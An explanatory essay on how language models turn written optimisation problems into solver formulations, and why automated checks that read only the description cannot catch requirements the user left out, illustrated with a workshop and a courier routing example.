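# Misformulations that automated checks miss because the description leaves the user's intent open

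## How a written description becomes a solver's answer

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best choice that a set of rules allows. Firms and public bodies use it to plan production, route deliveries, schedule staff and decide which power stations to run. A solver is a program that takes a problem stated as mathematics and returns the best answer. Someone has to state the problem that way first, which takes training. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Gurobi, the maker of a leading solver, in which 81% of its commercial users held an advanced degree.

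Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. A user describes the problem in ordinary words, an LLM writes the mathematics and the code, and a solver produces a plan. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and calls the correctness of the mathematics their central challenge. Researchers working on that challenge mostly study whether the mathematics matches the description. But the description may not fully express what the user wants. If the user forgets to mention a requirement, the mathematics may fit the text perfectly and still produce a useless plan, and automated checks that start from the same text tend to miss the problem.

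### From the description to the plan

Suppose the owner of a workshop types the following.

> My workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns 50 euros profit and takes 4 hours. A chair earns 30 euros and takes 2 hours. I have 40 hours. What should I make to earn the most?

This text is the *description*. The owner's *intent* is the problem she wants solved, including any requirement she did not write down. We assume for now that the description leaves nothing out.

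The LLM first turns the description into a *formulation*, a mathematical model with three main parts. The decision variables stand for what the owner can choose, here the number of tables, T, and the number of chairs, C. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, here profit. The constraints are the conditions any plan must meet.

```
maximise     50T + 30C
subject to   4T + 2C ≤ 40
             T, C whole numbers, 0 or more
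```

A plan is *feasible* if it meets every constraint. Making ten tables and no chairs takes exactly 40 hours, so that plan is feasible, and it earns 500 euros. Adding one chair would bring the total to 42 hours and make the plan infeasible. A plan is *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible plan does better on the objective. Here one can find the optimal plan by hand. A table earns 12.50 euros per hour of work and a chair earns 15, so the optimal plan spends all 40 hours on chairs, making 20 of them and earning 600 euros.

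Nobody solves larger problems this way, so the LLM writes a short program, usually in Python, that passes the formulation to a solver. The solver returns values for the variables and the objective, along with a status. The status is ideally "optimal". "Infeasible" means that no plan meets all the constraints, and "unbounded" means that the objective can grow without limit. The last step puts the result back into words, and the owner reads that she should make 20 chairs and no tables for a profit of 600 euros.

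Real systems divide the work more finely. OptiMUS-0.3, built by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, first extracts the numbers from the description and lists each constraint and the objective as a sentence. It then writes each sentence as mathematics, writes code for each of these, joins the pieces of code and runs the program. If the program crashes, the LLM gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.

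LLMs are more accurate when they can run their program, see its output and revise the code. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this loop with a single attempt by the same LLM. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the loop raised average accuracy over nine sets of test problems from 46.47% to 65.21%. The gain was only about six percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter model of the same family.

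A loop of this kind can repair only mistakes that produce a symptom. If the LLM forgot the 40-hour limit, for example, profit could grow forever, the solver would report "unbounded", and the missing line would be easy to guess. Most formulation mistakes are harder to detect. Peran and colleagues report that sending error messages back to the LLM addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors; the remaining programs run without errors but solve the wrong problem. They cite a set of 190 retail problems with many interacting constraints, on which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced programs that reached a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but had a correct formulation only 0.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 is no longer a leading model and the problems were hard, so a gap this large should not be taken as typical. The gap exists because a solver finds the best plan for whatever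 formulation it receives, so an "optimal" result does not show that the formulation was right.

### The order for five tables

The workshop has a standing order for 5 tables. The order is so much a matter of routine that the owner never mentioned it.

The customer's order for five tables adds the constraint T ≥ 5. Five tables take 20 hours and earn 250 euros, and the remaining 20 hours are enough for 10 chairs, which earn 300 euros. The best plan is therefore 5 tables and 10 chairs, for 550 euros. The first plan, 20 chairs and no tables, earned 50 euros more only because it left out the customer's tables, and the new constraint makes it infeasible.

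A different failure would occur if the LLM misread the description and wrote 4 hours per chair instead of 2. Tables and chairs would then take equally long, and since tables earn more, the solver would return 10 tables, no chairs and 500 euros. This is a *translation error*, meaning that the formulation contradicts or omits something in the description. Such errors can be hard to spot. *VeriSimpl* (2026), which presents a method for checking formulations with a solver, points out that a wrong formulation can look very similar to the right one. But a careful enough comparison will find the error here, because the description has a 2 where the formulation has a 4.

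There is no such evidence for the missing order. Every number in the first formulation is right, every sentence of the description has its counterpart in the mathematics, and the solver's answer is correct for that formulation. The formulation still doesn't match the owner's intent because the description left out the order, which makes this a *misformulation from omission*. A better translator would have fixed the chair's 4 hours, but the order for 5 tables has to come from the owner or from something that records what she knows.

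Not every omission does harm. The owner also never wrote that she wants whole tables and chairs, but the formulation above uses whole numbers anyway, since nobody sells half a chair. Descriptions often rely on such common knowledge. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text about power stations that only implies some constraints, which a human expert has to infer. We still need to define more closely when a text and general knowledge together determine the formulation, and when they leave two or more formulations possible.

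Developers can use several automated checks to catch a bad formulation before anyone acts on it. *Back-translation* turns the formulation back into words or an outline and compares the result with the description. *Formulation agreement* means generating several formulations from the same description and trusting what most of them share. A *solution check* tests the solver's answer, or how that answer changes with the numbers in the description.

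### How benchmarks score a pipeline

Published accuracy figures for these systems come from benchmarks, which are collections of descriptions, each with a stored answer. This answer is usually one number, the optimal value of the objective, which would be 600 for the workshop.

In the procedure Luo and colleagues describe, the system receives the description and its data, then submits either an optimal value or a verdict that the problem is infeasible or unbounded. A grader compares the submission with the stored answer, which stays hidden until then. A missing or unreadable submission counts as a failure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, accept a relative difference from the stored answer of less than one in a million, which for the workshop is less than a tenth of a cent. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, accept one in a thousand, or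 about 60 cents.

Comparing optimal values is convenient because correct formulations can look quite different and still have the same optimal value, but a wrong formulation can have that value too. If the LLM had written 5 hours per table instead of 4, chairs would still be the better use of time, the solver would still return 20 chairs and 600 euros, and the grader would mark the answer correct. Xiao and colleagues name this as the main weakness of scoring by value. Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an LLM could reach a perfect objective value with only half of the required constraints.

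Some scoring methods are stricter. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues require the plan to match as well as the value, but this would not have caught the 5-hour table, because the plan is the same. NL4Opt, an early competition and now a standard benchmark of short textbook-style problems, compared the formulation's coefficients with those of a reference formulation, which would have caught the 5-hour table.

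No version of the scoring would catch the missing order, because the benchmark's stored answer is 600, which is correct for the text as written. A system that guessed the order and answered 550 would solve the owner's problem correctly and score zero.

So the score presupposes a complete description. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues explicitly assume that the description "contains all the information needed to model the optimization problem". They add that users in practice may give ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and that real modelling usually takes many rounds of drafting and feedback. Other benchmarks have complete descriptions because of how researchers build them. For OPT-Engine, a program first generates the numbers of a problem, such as the distances between cities on a delivery tour, and solves it. A template then turns the solved problem into text, an LLM rewrites the text as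 a business story, and a validation step confirms that the rewriting preserved the constraints and the objective. According to *OptSkills* (2026), researchers built MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark of industrial problems, by working back from real models in MIPLIB 2017, a public library of optimisation problems. They produced 223 verified descriptions, each corresponding one-to-one to the original mathematics. Because the mathematics came first in both benchmarks, a requirement can be missing from the text only if the rewriting left it out, and the researchers can check for such omissions against the original.

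To make training material, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM take problems with all their numbers in the text and move the numbers into separate data files. They worried that the LLM might drop a constraint, so that the stored answer would no longer fit the problem and no error message would reveal the mistake. They therefore had a second LLM compare each new version with the original, and a third solve the new version to see whether it got the stored answer. Of the problems that had passed an initial check of their structure and numbers, 86.2% passed the comparison, and 82.1% of those passed the re-solving. These checks can detect a lost constraint because the original text and its answer are available, whereas the workshop owner's message has no fuller version to compare it with.

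Benchmarks contain many flawed descriptions. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts check seven benchmarks by hand, and they found errors in at least 26.4% of the NL4Opt problems and at least 54% of those in IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from various industries. The errors included wrong stored answers, faulty logic in the descriptions and poorly defined numbers. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that some benchmark texts leave even human experts unsure whether a quantity has to be a whole number. Such texts still don't test incomplete descriptions in any useful way, because only one reading matches the stored answer and the others are marked wrong. Xiao and colleagues treated the faulty problems as defects and filtered them out. This is right for measuring translation, but it makes the benchmark's texts less like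 what a busy owner types.

In results that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 95.5% of the NL4Opt problems right on a single attempt, but only 29.1% of the MIPLIB-NL problems. The best result on MIPLIB-NL was 40.9%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Translating short, simple descriptions is therefore close to solved, while industrial problems remain hard even when the text and data files contain everything needed. Part of that difficulty has little to do with language, because the MIPLIB-NL problems keep their data in external files and can be very large, and the scoring gives no credit for a plan that falls slightly short of the best one. Neither benchmark measures how often a user's own description matches her intent, so a system could score 100% on both and still send the workshop owner a plan with no tables in it.

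In real use there is no stored answer, because someone who already had the optimal value would have little need for the pipeline. The owner receives a plan, a profit of 600 euros and the word "optimal". Automated checks can compare these with her message and with one another, but only she can compare them with the order for five tables, and she will do so only if she thinks of it.

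## What it means for a description to leave the formulation open

Another workshop owner could send the same message about tables and chairs but have no standing order. For her, 20 chairs and no tables would be the right plan. The message is an *underspecified description* because it fits both owners' intents, which need different formulations. Researchers have proposed narrower definitions, and some of them would not count this message as underspecified.

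### Definitions in use

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, define completeness by imagining the gaps filled. A *completion* is one way of settling what the text leaves open. Let P be the problem statement so far, B(P) the set of plausible completions, and φ(P, c) the structure of the formulation that results from adding completion c, meaning its decision variables, objective and constraints. The statement is *formulation-complete* if

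```
|{ φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P) }| = 1
```

The bars denote the number of distinct structures in the set. If that number is 1, every plausible way of filling the gaps leads to the same structure. If it is 2 or more, the statement is incomplete. A fact is *formulation-critical* if its value can change the structure.

For the workshop, one completion is "there is an order for at least five tables" and another is "there are no orders". The first adds the constraint T ≥ 5, so if both are plausible, the count is at least 2 and the message is incomplete. If only the second is plausible, the count is 1 and the message is complete. Whether the message is complete therefore depends on what counts as "plausible", which Ge and colleagues do not define.

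She, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The First Step of Decision Making*, allow for both errors and omissions in a description, and call either one an issue. S(d) is the set of specifications that remain possible given a description d, counting equivalent formulations once. An issue is *recoverable* if S(d) has at least one member and all its members imply the same correction. The description is *source-sufficient* if every issue under assessment is recoverable. Suppose a manager gives the budget as "approximately 80" when it is exactly 100. The word "approximately" is a reason to doubt the figure, but the issue is recoverable only if the exact total follows from the rest of the description.

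This definition assumes that the issue has already been identified and covers only whether the evidence settles it. An annotator who knows about the five tables would list the missing order as an issue, find nothing in the message that yields "at least five tables", and call the message source-insufficient. A checker who has only the message would not know to list that issue, so the message would count as sufficient. She and her colleagues restrict their automated checker to modelling issues that the description expresses.

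Li, Kim and Wang (2025) distinguish *semantic ambiguity* from *underspecification* in *QuestBench*, a set of logic, planning and arithmetic puzzles with one fact removed. Semantic ambiguity arises when someone turns the words into variables and constraints and finds several readings, each of which has an answer. Underspecification arises after the reading is settled, when the known values and constraints do not determine the quantity asked for. In their example of underspecification, Janet had some eggs and ate one. The equation is y = x₀ − 1, but nobody can work out y without knowing how many eggs she started with.

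The workshop message is neither ambiguous nor underspecified by this test. It has one natural reading, and the solver finds its answer, 600 euros. The missing fact in Janet's case prevents an answer, but a missing constraint in an optimisation problem usually enlarges the set of feasible plans, and the solver picks the best plan from the larger set. *QuestBench*'s definition therefore suits missing numbers much better than missing rules.

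### What can be missing

The simplest thing a user can leave out is a number. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) assume that the text fixes the structure of the formulation and omits only figures, such as a capacity or the cost of overtime. They point out that users may not realise an omitted quantity matters. Ge and colleagues instead keep all the numbers in their test cases and remove only rules, objectives and modelling assumptions. Their definition also would not catch a missing number. If the owner had written that her hours were limited, without giving a figure, every completion would include a constraint of the form 4T + 2C ≤ H. Because the structure would always be the same, the message would be formulation-complete, even though no solver could run the model without a value for H.

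A number can also be absent from the text but obtainable from data the user supplied. In *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026), the problems come with data from which the LLM has to compute some values and forecast others from past observations. Here, a number counts as omitted only if neither the text nor the accompanying data determines it.

The user may instead leave out a rule or the objective. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a problem in the IndustryOR benchmark that had no objective, and they repaired it by adding one, to minimise pollution. Another problem had two conflicting goals, minimum cost and maximum coverage, and its description gave no way to trade one against the other.

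Numbers and rules are harder to separate than this suggests. Sadeghi and colleagues list the penalty for unmet demand among the missing numbers, while Ge and colleagues treat whether unmet demand carries a penalty as a missing rule. The table order can also count as either. It is a missing rule if the formulation has no line about minimum quantities, and a missing number if the LLM habitually writes T ≥ m and sets m to zero. So whether two completions have "the same structure" depends partly on how the modeller usually writes constraints.

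In a third kind of omission, the user states a fact but misremembers it or gives only part of it. She and colleagues describe a production planner who reports regular working capacity but forgets the overtime already scheduled. The solver then recommends outsourcing orders that the plant could have handled itself. Suppose the workshop owner writes 40 hours and forgets that her assistant will work 8 more on Saturday at no extra cost. Ignoring the table order, the best plan would be 24 chairs and 720 euros, so the plan for 20 chairs leaves those 8 hours unused. The formulation has no blank where the missing hours should go, because the 40 is already entered there.

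### Whether a reader could notice

For anyone designing a check, it matters at least as much whether a reader could detect the omission. A *visible gap* is an omission that a careful reader can notice from the text or from general knowledge of such problems. An *unsignalled requirement* is one that this particular user has but that neither the text nor general knowledge gives any reason to suspect.

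When a description mentions a rule but omits a number the rule needs, the gap is always visible, because nobody can write the constraint without that number. For example, an airline problem in OptMATH, a benchmark built from problem generators, gives the cost of assigning one aircraft to two routes, followed by "and so on". Any reader who tries to fill in the cost table will notice the missing costs, and a missing objective is just as easy to notice.

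Other rules may or may not leave a trace in the description. Someone who has planned deliveries knows to ask whether a time window is strict, even if the text gives only the times. Misremembered facts usually leave no trace unless the user hedges. "About 40 hours, I think" would make the workshop's hours a visible gap, but the reader still couldn't recover the right figure from it.

The order for five tables is an unsignalled requirement because nothing in the message suggests an order more than other constraints a workshop might have, or tables more than chairs. A careful reader might suspect an order because workshops often have them, but workshops also run short of wood, promise a shop no more than a dozen chairs, or keep a bench free for repairs, and each of these would change the formulation. An unsignalled requirement differs from a visible gap only in degree, and a reader with experience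 of this trade or this customer would see more than a stranger.

### Hard cases

When building their test set, Ge and colleagues withheld a fact only if the remaining text did not already determine its mathematical meaning, so they had to judge borderline cases. In a production plan, "15,000 available hours" already implies an upper limit. But a demand of 1,000 units does not settle whether the factory must deliver them on time. Suppose the factory starts with no stock and can make 800 units in June and 1,200 in July, and customers want 1,000 in each month. If late delivery is forbidden, the problem is infeasible. If it is allowed, the factory can deliver the remaining 200 June units in July and meet the whole demand. Both rules are common in business, so the description leaves a real gap that a reader can see.

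Conventions are harder to judge. A reader can safely assume that a workshop makes a whole, non-negative number of chairs, but "units of product" might be litres or tonnes, which can be fractional. *OptiMind*, by Zhang and colleagues, prints an IndustryOR problem with this ambiguity and a second one. A company makes products A and B, which earn £30 and £10 per unit and take 6 and 3 hours, with 40 hours available. It must make at least three times as much B as A. One unit of A needs four times the storage space of one unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A. The text doesn't say whether the units must be whole or whether B takes up storage space that A could use. The four possible readings give four different maximum profits.

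| | Storage limit applies to A alone | A and B share the space |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units only | £150 | £140 |
| Fractions allowed | £160 | £146.67 |

Zhang and colleagues corrected the benchmark's stored answer from £146.67 to £160. They present the problem as an example of doubt about whether quantities must be whole numbers, but both answers allow fractions. The answers differ because they rest on different readings of the storage sentence. Even specialists looking for one gap in a short text could resolve another without mentioning it. The problem is ambiguous in *QuestBench*'s terms because every version has an answer.

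A description of a delivery problem may not say whether the courier must return to the depot. Suppose one customer is 1 km west of the depot and another is 3 km east. If the courier must return, the trip is 8 km in either order. If the day ends at the last customer, going west first takes 5 km and going east first takes 7 km. Ge and colleagues put this omission in their most serious category, for omissions that can change the problem itself. A modeller might argue that convention settles the question, because textbook routing problems normally end at the depot. That argument fails under the standard used by She and colleagues, which accepts evidence from the text, necessary mathematical relationships and objective facts about the world, but not conventional assumptions of the field. Under this standard, a model can rule out making half a chair because of a fact about the world, but it can't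 assume a return to the depot because that is only a convention. This seems the right place to draw the line, since a courier who drives home from the last stop breaks only a convention.

### Is every description incomplete?

A sceptic can reply that completeness is a useless concept if it requires a description to say everything, because no description would pass. The owner also didn't mention the colour of the chairs or the name of the street. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language, and people manage well with it.

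Ge and colleagues' definition counts only omissions that can change the formulation. Leaving out colour doesn't count, because every completion about colour gives the same variables, objective and constraints. A stricter test is whether the omission would change the plan. A standing order for five *chairs* would add the constraint C ≥ 5 and so alter the formulation, but the solver would still choose 20 chairs, so leaving the order out would do no harm this week.

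This removes the trivial omissions, but it leaves open which completions are plausible enough to include. If the set includes every requirement that some workshop might have, no message will ever be complete. If it includes only what the text suggests, the workshop message is complete and the plan without tables is correct. A threshold low enough to include the order for five tables also includes the wood shortage, the limit on chairs and all the other possibilities, so the verdict "incomplete" does not show what is missing.

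Judges also disagree about where the threshold lies. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of underspecified questions, left out a popular dataset partly because its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a complete record of a task and hiding some of its facts, so they know what is missing without having to judge what is plausible. But the record may itself be incomplete. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that the supposedly full specifications in one programming benchmark of this kind are underspecified.

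She and her colleagues replace "plausible" with their rules of evidence, which are more precise, but someone still has to apply them. For their benchmark, an LLM did this in three passes. It labelled each issue without seeing the original problem, audited the labels against the original, and resolved the disagreements. The labels are therefore one model's judgement under strict instructions. They are good enough for comparing systems, but they can't show that a human planner would judge the issues the same way.

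### How often descriptions have gaps

The best figures come from benchmarks. In *OptiMind*, Zhang and colleagues had optimisation specialists review three benchmarks four times over a month. They found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in MAMO-Complex (a set of undergraduate-level problems) and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. In many of these problems, only the stored answer was wrong, so the shares with any gap in the text were smaller.

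| Kind of gap | IndustryOR | MAMO-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 0% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Ambiguous | 11% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Underspecified | 5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole numbers or fractions unclear | 4% | 20.4% | 0% |

Some problems fall under more than one heading, so adding up a column gives an upper limit of 20% for IndustryOR, about 29% for MAMO-Complex and about 36% for OptMATH. In a larger set of training problems, an LLM flagged 180 of 2,700 as incomplete, or just under 7%. Much of the variation comes from how each benchmark was created, and we can infer little about users from it.

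Figures from the studies of incomplete descriptions are even less suitable as estimates. Only 22% of She and colleagues' test descriptions are source-sufficient, but the researchers aimed to insert three errors into each. Ge and colleagues' 100 cases have 178 missing facts because a program hid about half of the eligible facts.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often real optimisation requests are underspecified, and the nearest evidence concerns other kinds of question. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o labelled more than 75% of 500 real ChatGPT queries as underspecified. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* used an automatic classifier on collections of factual questions and found that between 15.9% and 53.4% were underspecified, depending on the collection. These results make it likely that underspecified optimisation requests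 are common too, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because the labels come from models and people asking for a production plan write a different kind of message.

All of these counts also miss requirements that the descriptions give no sign of, because the specialists and the classifiers worked from the text alone. A benchmark problem has no real user who could have left out an order for five tables, and in a real request the missing order would not show up in the message. Counting such requirements would mean collecting real requests and then finding out from the users, perhaps weeks later, what they had forgotten to say.

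## Why a check that reads only the description cannot supply what it leaves out

When the two workshop owners send the same message, they get the same plan, which suits only the one without a standing order. A check that reads only the message cannot stop only the other owner's plan, because it cannot tell which owner sent the message.

This limit applies to every *text-only check*, which is an automated check that uses only the description, things generated from it (such as the formulation and the solver's answer) and the checker's general knowledge. The argument has three premises, and most objections amount to denying one of them.

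### From the same message to the same verdict

The first premise is that an LLM builds the formulation from the description, from general knowledge acquired in training, and from chance, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. The second premise is that the check's verdict comes from the same sources. The check may also look at the formulation and the solver's answer, but these came from the description. The third premise is that two users with different intents can write the same description.

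When two users do write the same description, the pipeline receives the same input from both, and the random draws have nothing to do with what either of them wants. The check might approve one owner's plan and reject the other's, but the opposite result was just as likely. In symbols:

```
P(verdict | text, intent) = P(verdict | text)
```

The bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a verdict, such as "approved", for someone who knows both the text and what the user wanted. The right side is the probability for someone who knows only the text. Because the two are equal, the verdict and the intent are *conditionally independent* given the text, so among users who sent the same message, the verdict gives no information about what each one wanted.

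Information theory has a more general result, the data processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a car until the number plate looks crisp, but if the blur destroyed the digits, the crisp ones are guesses. Applied to the pipeline, the inequality is

```
I(intent; verdict) ≤ I(intent; text)
```

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Among users who sent identical texts, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too. The usual reference is Theorem 2.8.1 in Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006). *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites it in arguing that raters who read only what an AI system writes cannot identify the part of its behaviour that the writing does not predict.

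*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) applies the inequality to prompts. In its example, a user with enterprise clients in mind asks for a competitive analysis of a product and gets a polished one about the consumer market. Peng's theorem is that if a detail is missing from the prompt, and the prompt and the model's training together do not reveal it, no processing of the two can recover it. This is nearly a tautology, because it assumes that the detail is unavailable. The harder question is how often real omissions meet that assumption.

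Researchers who study computer-written code have reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) treats a user's intent as the set of programs the user would accept. A precise specification drawn from the user's description normally allows a larger set, because the user left some things unsaid. Software can test whether a program meets the specification, but only the user can settle whether the program is one they would accept. Councilman and colleagues call this "a property of the problem" rather than a design choice in their system.

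A request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, an example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), illustrates the third premise. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user wants 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, while another wants 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. Both could type the same request, and a test written from the request alone would have to pick one reading.

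### The most that any text-only pipeline can get right

The omission also limits how often a pipeline can be right. Suppose 100 dispatchers send identical routing requests that leave out whether the courier must return to the depot. Sixty want the courier to return, and 40 want the route to end at the last customer. A formulation counts as correct if it requires a return exactly when the dispatcher wants one.

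A pipeline that always requires a return is right for 60 dispatchers, and one that never does is right for 40. A pipeline that requires a return at random, with probability q, is right on average for

```
60q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 20q
```

dispatchers. This is largest when q is 1, so 60 is the maximum. Tossing a coin gives 50. It may seem sensible to copy the proportions and require a return in a random 60% of cases, but that gives only 52.

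The same reasoning works for any number of intents. Let pᵢ be the share of senders who have intent i, and qᵢ the probability that the pipeline produces the formulation for intent i. If no formulation suits two intents, then

```
P(correct) = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ max pᵢ
```

Multiplying pᵢ by qᵢ is valid only because the pipeline's output is independent of the intent given the text. The qᵢ add up to at most 1, so the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ cannot exceed the largest pᵢ, which is the share of the most common intent. A random pipeline may exceed this share by chance, but not on average.

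Adding a check doesn't raise the ceiling. Suppose the pipeline always requires a return and a text-only check rejects 30% of the results. On average it throws out 18 of the 60 correct formulations and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 that remain, 42 are correct, which is still 60%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for the effect of a check:

```
odds after approval = odds before × (share of right answers approved ÷ share of wrong answers approved)
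```

Here the check approves 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 60 to 40.

A text-only check can still improve a careless pipeline. If the pipeline decides by coin toss whether to require a return, about 50 of its 100 formulations will require one, and 30 of those will be correct. A check that approves only these 50 raises the share of correct results from 50% to 60%. No text-only check can raise it further, and a second check of the same kind would approve everything the first approved. Aksu proves more generally that no series of checks working from the same evidence can beat the best decision made directly from that evidence.

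Checks whose mistakes are independent do far better. In Aksu's worked example, an answer starts with a 55% chance of being right, and each check approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five independent checks has less than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Five readings of the dispatcher's request are not independent, because all five lack the same fact. Agreement among LLMs can mislead for the same reason. Councilman and colleagues asked six LLMs for code to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They meant a copy within a remote machine, but all six LLMs wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine.

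Suppose the pipeline now asks each dispatcher whether the courier must return, and 95% of the answers in each group are correct. If it follows the answers, it gets 57 of the 60 and 38 of the 40 right, or 95 in all. The gain of 35 comes entirely from the dispatchers' answers. Even rather unreliable answers would help, since following them beats the ceiling whenever more than 60% are correct.

The ceiling applies to formulations, but the same plan can sometimes serve users who need different formulations. In the earlier example with one customer on each side of the depot, a formulation with no return sends the courier to the nearer customer first. That order is just as good for a courier who does return, so a pipeline that never required a return would give all 100 dispatchers a suitable order of visits. But for the 60 who need the courier to return, the plan would end 3 km from the depot,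 and its stated distance of 5 km would leave out the trip back.

### Objections to the premises

General knowledge may usually settle what a description leaves out, so not every omission is a disaster, but a check that reads only the description still can't identify the exceptions. Perhaps nearly every courier firm wants its vans back at night, and any capable LLM knows this. The split might then be 98 to 2 and the ceiling 98, in which case the pipeline would do better to assume a return than to take a 95% reliable answer at face value. The two remaining dispatchers would still get the wrong formulation, and nothing in their requests sets them apart from the other 98.

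General knowledge is this decisive more often in some tasks than in others. Peng calls a missing detail *public* if the model can predict it well enough from training and *private* if it is specific to the user. In a companion study that removed one kind of detail at a time from prompts, 68.5% of the combinations of detail, model and language were private. Business and technical tasks had the highest private share and travel planning the lowest. The figure is not an estimate for production plans, because the prompts weren't optimisation requests and the evidence comes from the theory's proposer. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that training covers most of what users leave out.

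It's also possible to attack the third premise. Real descriptions run to several paragraphs, no two are identical, and people who want different things tend to phrase their requests differently. Suppose half of the 100 dispatchers write about the courier's "round" and half about the courier's "deliveries", with these intents:

| Wording | Want a return | Want no return |
|---|---|---|
| "round" | 45 | 5 |
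| "deliveries" | 15 | 35 |

A pipeline that requires a return only when it sees "round" is right for 45 + 35 = 80 dispatchers. The wording carried a clue to the intent, and using it raised the number of correct formulations by 20. The objection therefore changes the calculation but leaves the argument standing. Each wording has its own ceiling, and the overall ceiling is their average, weighted by how often people use each wording:

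```
overall ceiling = Σ P(text) × max P(intent | text)
```

The sum runs over all texts, and the maximum is over the intents behind each one. Even if every description is unique, one can ask what the people who might have written it would have wanted. If, for each description, they would all have wanted the same thing, the ceiling is 100%. In practice nobody running a pipeline knows what share of these people would have had each intent, and finding out would mean asking the users.

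In the table, an LLM that overlooks the difference in wording stays at 60, while one that notices it reaches 80. A more capable model would also stay at 80 unless the requests contained another clue. Peng similarly argues that a larger model can turn some private details into public ones, but cannot recover a detail that is neither in the prompt nor in what it learned. Newer models should therefore make fewer avoidable mistakes on underspecified requests, but keep making the unavoidable ones.

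The second premise fails if the check has access to something besides the description. A check that searches the workshop's order book would find the five tables, but it would no longer be text-only, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Peng likewise excludes retrieved documents, stored memories of the user and further turns of conversation from the theorem. Less obvious sources count too, such as an account history showing that this firm's couriers take their vans home.

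Extra evidence can raise the limit but not remove it. Two owners might have the same message and the same order book, even though one of them accepted an order by phone this morning and hasn't written it down. The earlier equation still holds if "text" is replaced with "text and order book". But the new limit may be much higher, which matters more to someone running a workshop than the fact that a limit remains.

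*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) concludes from a related analysis that once errors shared by a group of automated critics are too common, adding more critics of the same family cannot reach the target accuracy. The remedies it lists include new sources of evidence, human expertise, independent training data and formal checks. These aren't equally useful when a requirement is missing. Independent training data may help a model guess the requirement better, but only up to the ceiling. A formal check needs a specification, and one derived from the description will also lack the table order. Tests that use a solver have the same problem because the solver receives only the formulation.

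### Noticing a gap without being able to fill it

A check can still warn that a description is incomplete. None of the 100 copies of the routing request specifies whether the courier returns, so a check can attach the same warning to each and be right every time. The warning satisfies P(verdict | text, intent) = P(verdict | text) because it doesn't vary with what the dispatcher wants. But the check cannot work out which 40 dispatchers want no return.

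Ge and colleagues distinguish between assuming a missing fact and flagging it in their scoring. If an LLM states, without asking, that every route returns to the depot, they record a silent assumption. If it lists the return as an unresolved issue, they don't. Neither response contains the missing fact, but the second lets the user supply it.

A program can also find gaps by comparing two stages of its own work. Councilman and colleagues propose listing the choices that generated code makes beyond what the specification requires, such as who will own a new file, and showing the user the list. The list can be made without knowing the user's intent, because it includes choices whether or not the user would approve of them. In their experiments, though, they skipped this step and accepted any program that met the specification.

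The study by She and colleagues allows a rough comparison between locating a problem and repairing it. Their test descriptions contain 533 errors that the text gives enough evidence to correct and 595 that it does not. The best system they tested, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, gave these results:

| | Located the error | Made the intended repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text settles the correction | 98.5% | 94.0% |
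| Text does not settle it | 94.7% | 80.4% |

The system located both kinds of error almost equally well, but the drop from locating to repairing was about three times as large where the text did not settle the correction. The 80.4% success rate on corrections that the text cannot support is consistent with the ceiling, because the model had trained on descriptions with errors inserted by the same process and so had good grounds for guessing. She and colleagues caution that a matching repair doesn't show that the text supported it.

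The automated checker, run on GPT-5.5, judges from a description alone whether it is sufficient. It flagged 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions, missing 37, and wrongly flagged 34 of the 91 sufficient ones. Such a check is useful, and better models may well reduce both kinds of mistake.

When the researchers removed expressions of doubt, such as "approximately", from the descriptions but left the errors in place, a smaller fine-tuned model still located 84.8% of the errors. This does not establish that an LLM can detect omissions that leave no trace, because the descriptions still contained other context, including relationships between numbers that could expose a mistake. The model had also learned from training which kinds of error the researchers tended to insert. Nobody inserted an error into the workshop owner's message, and an owner with no orders at all would have written the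 same message.

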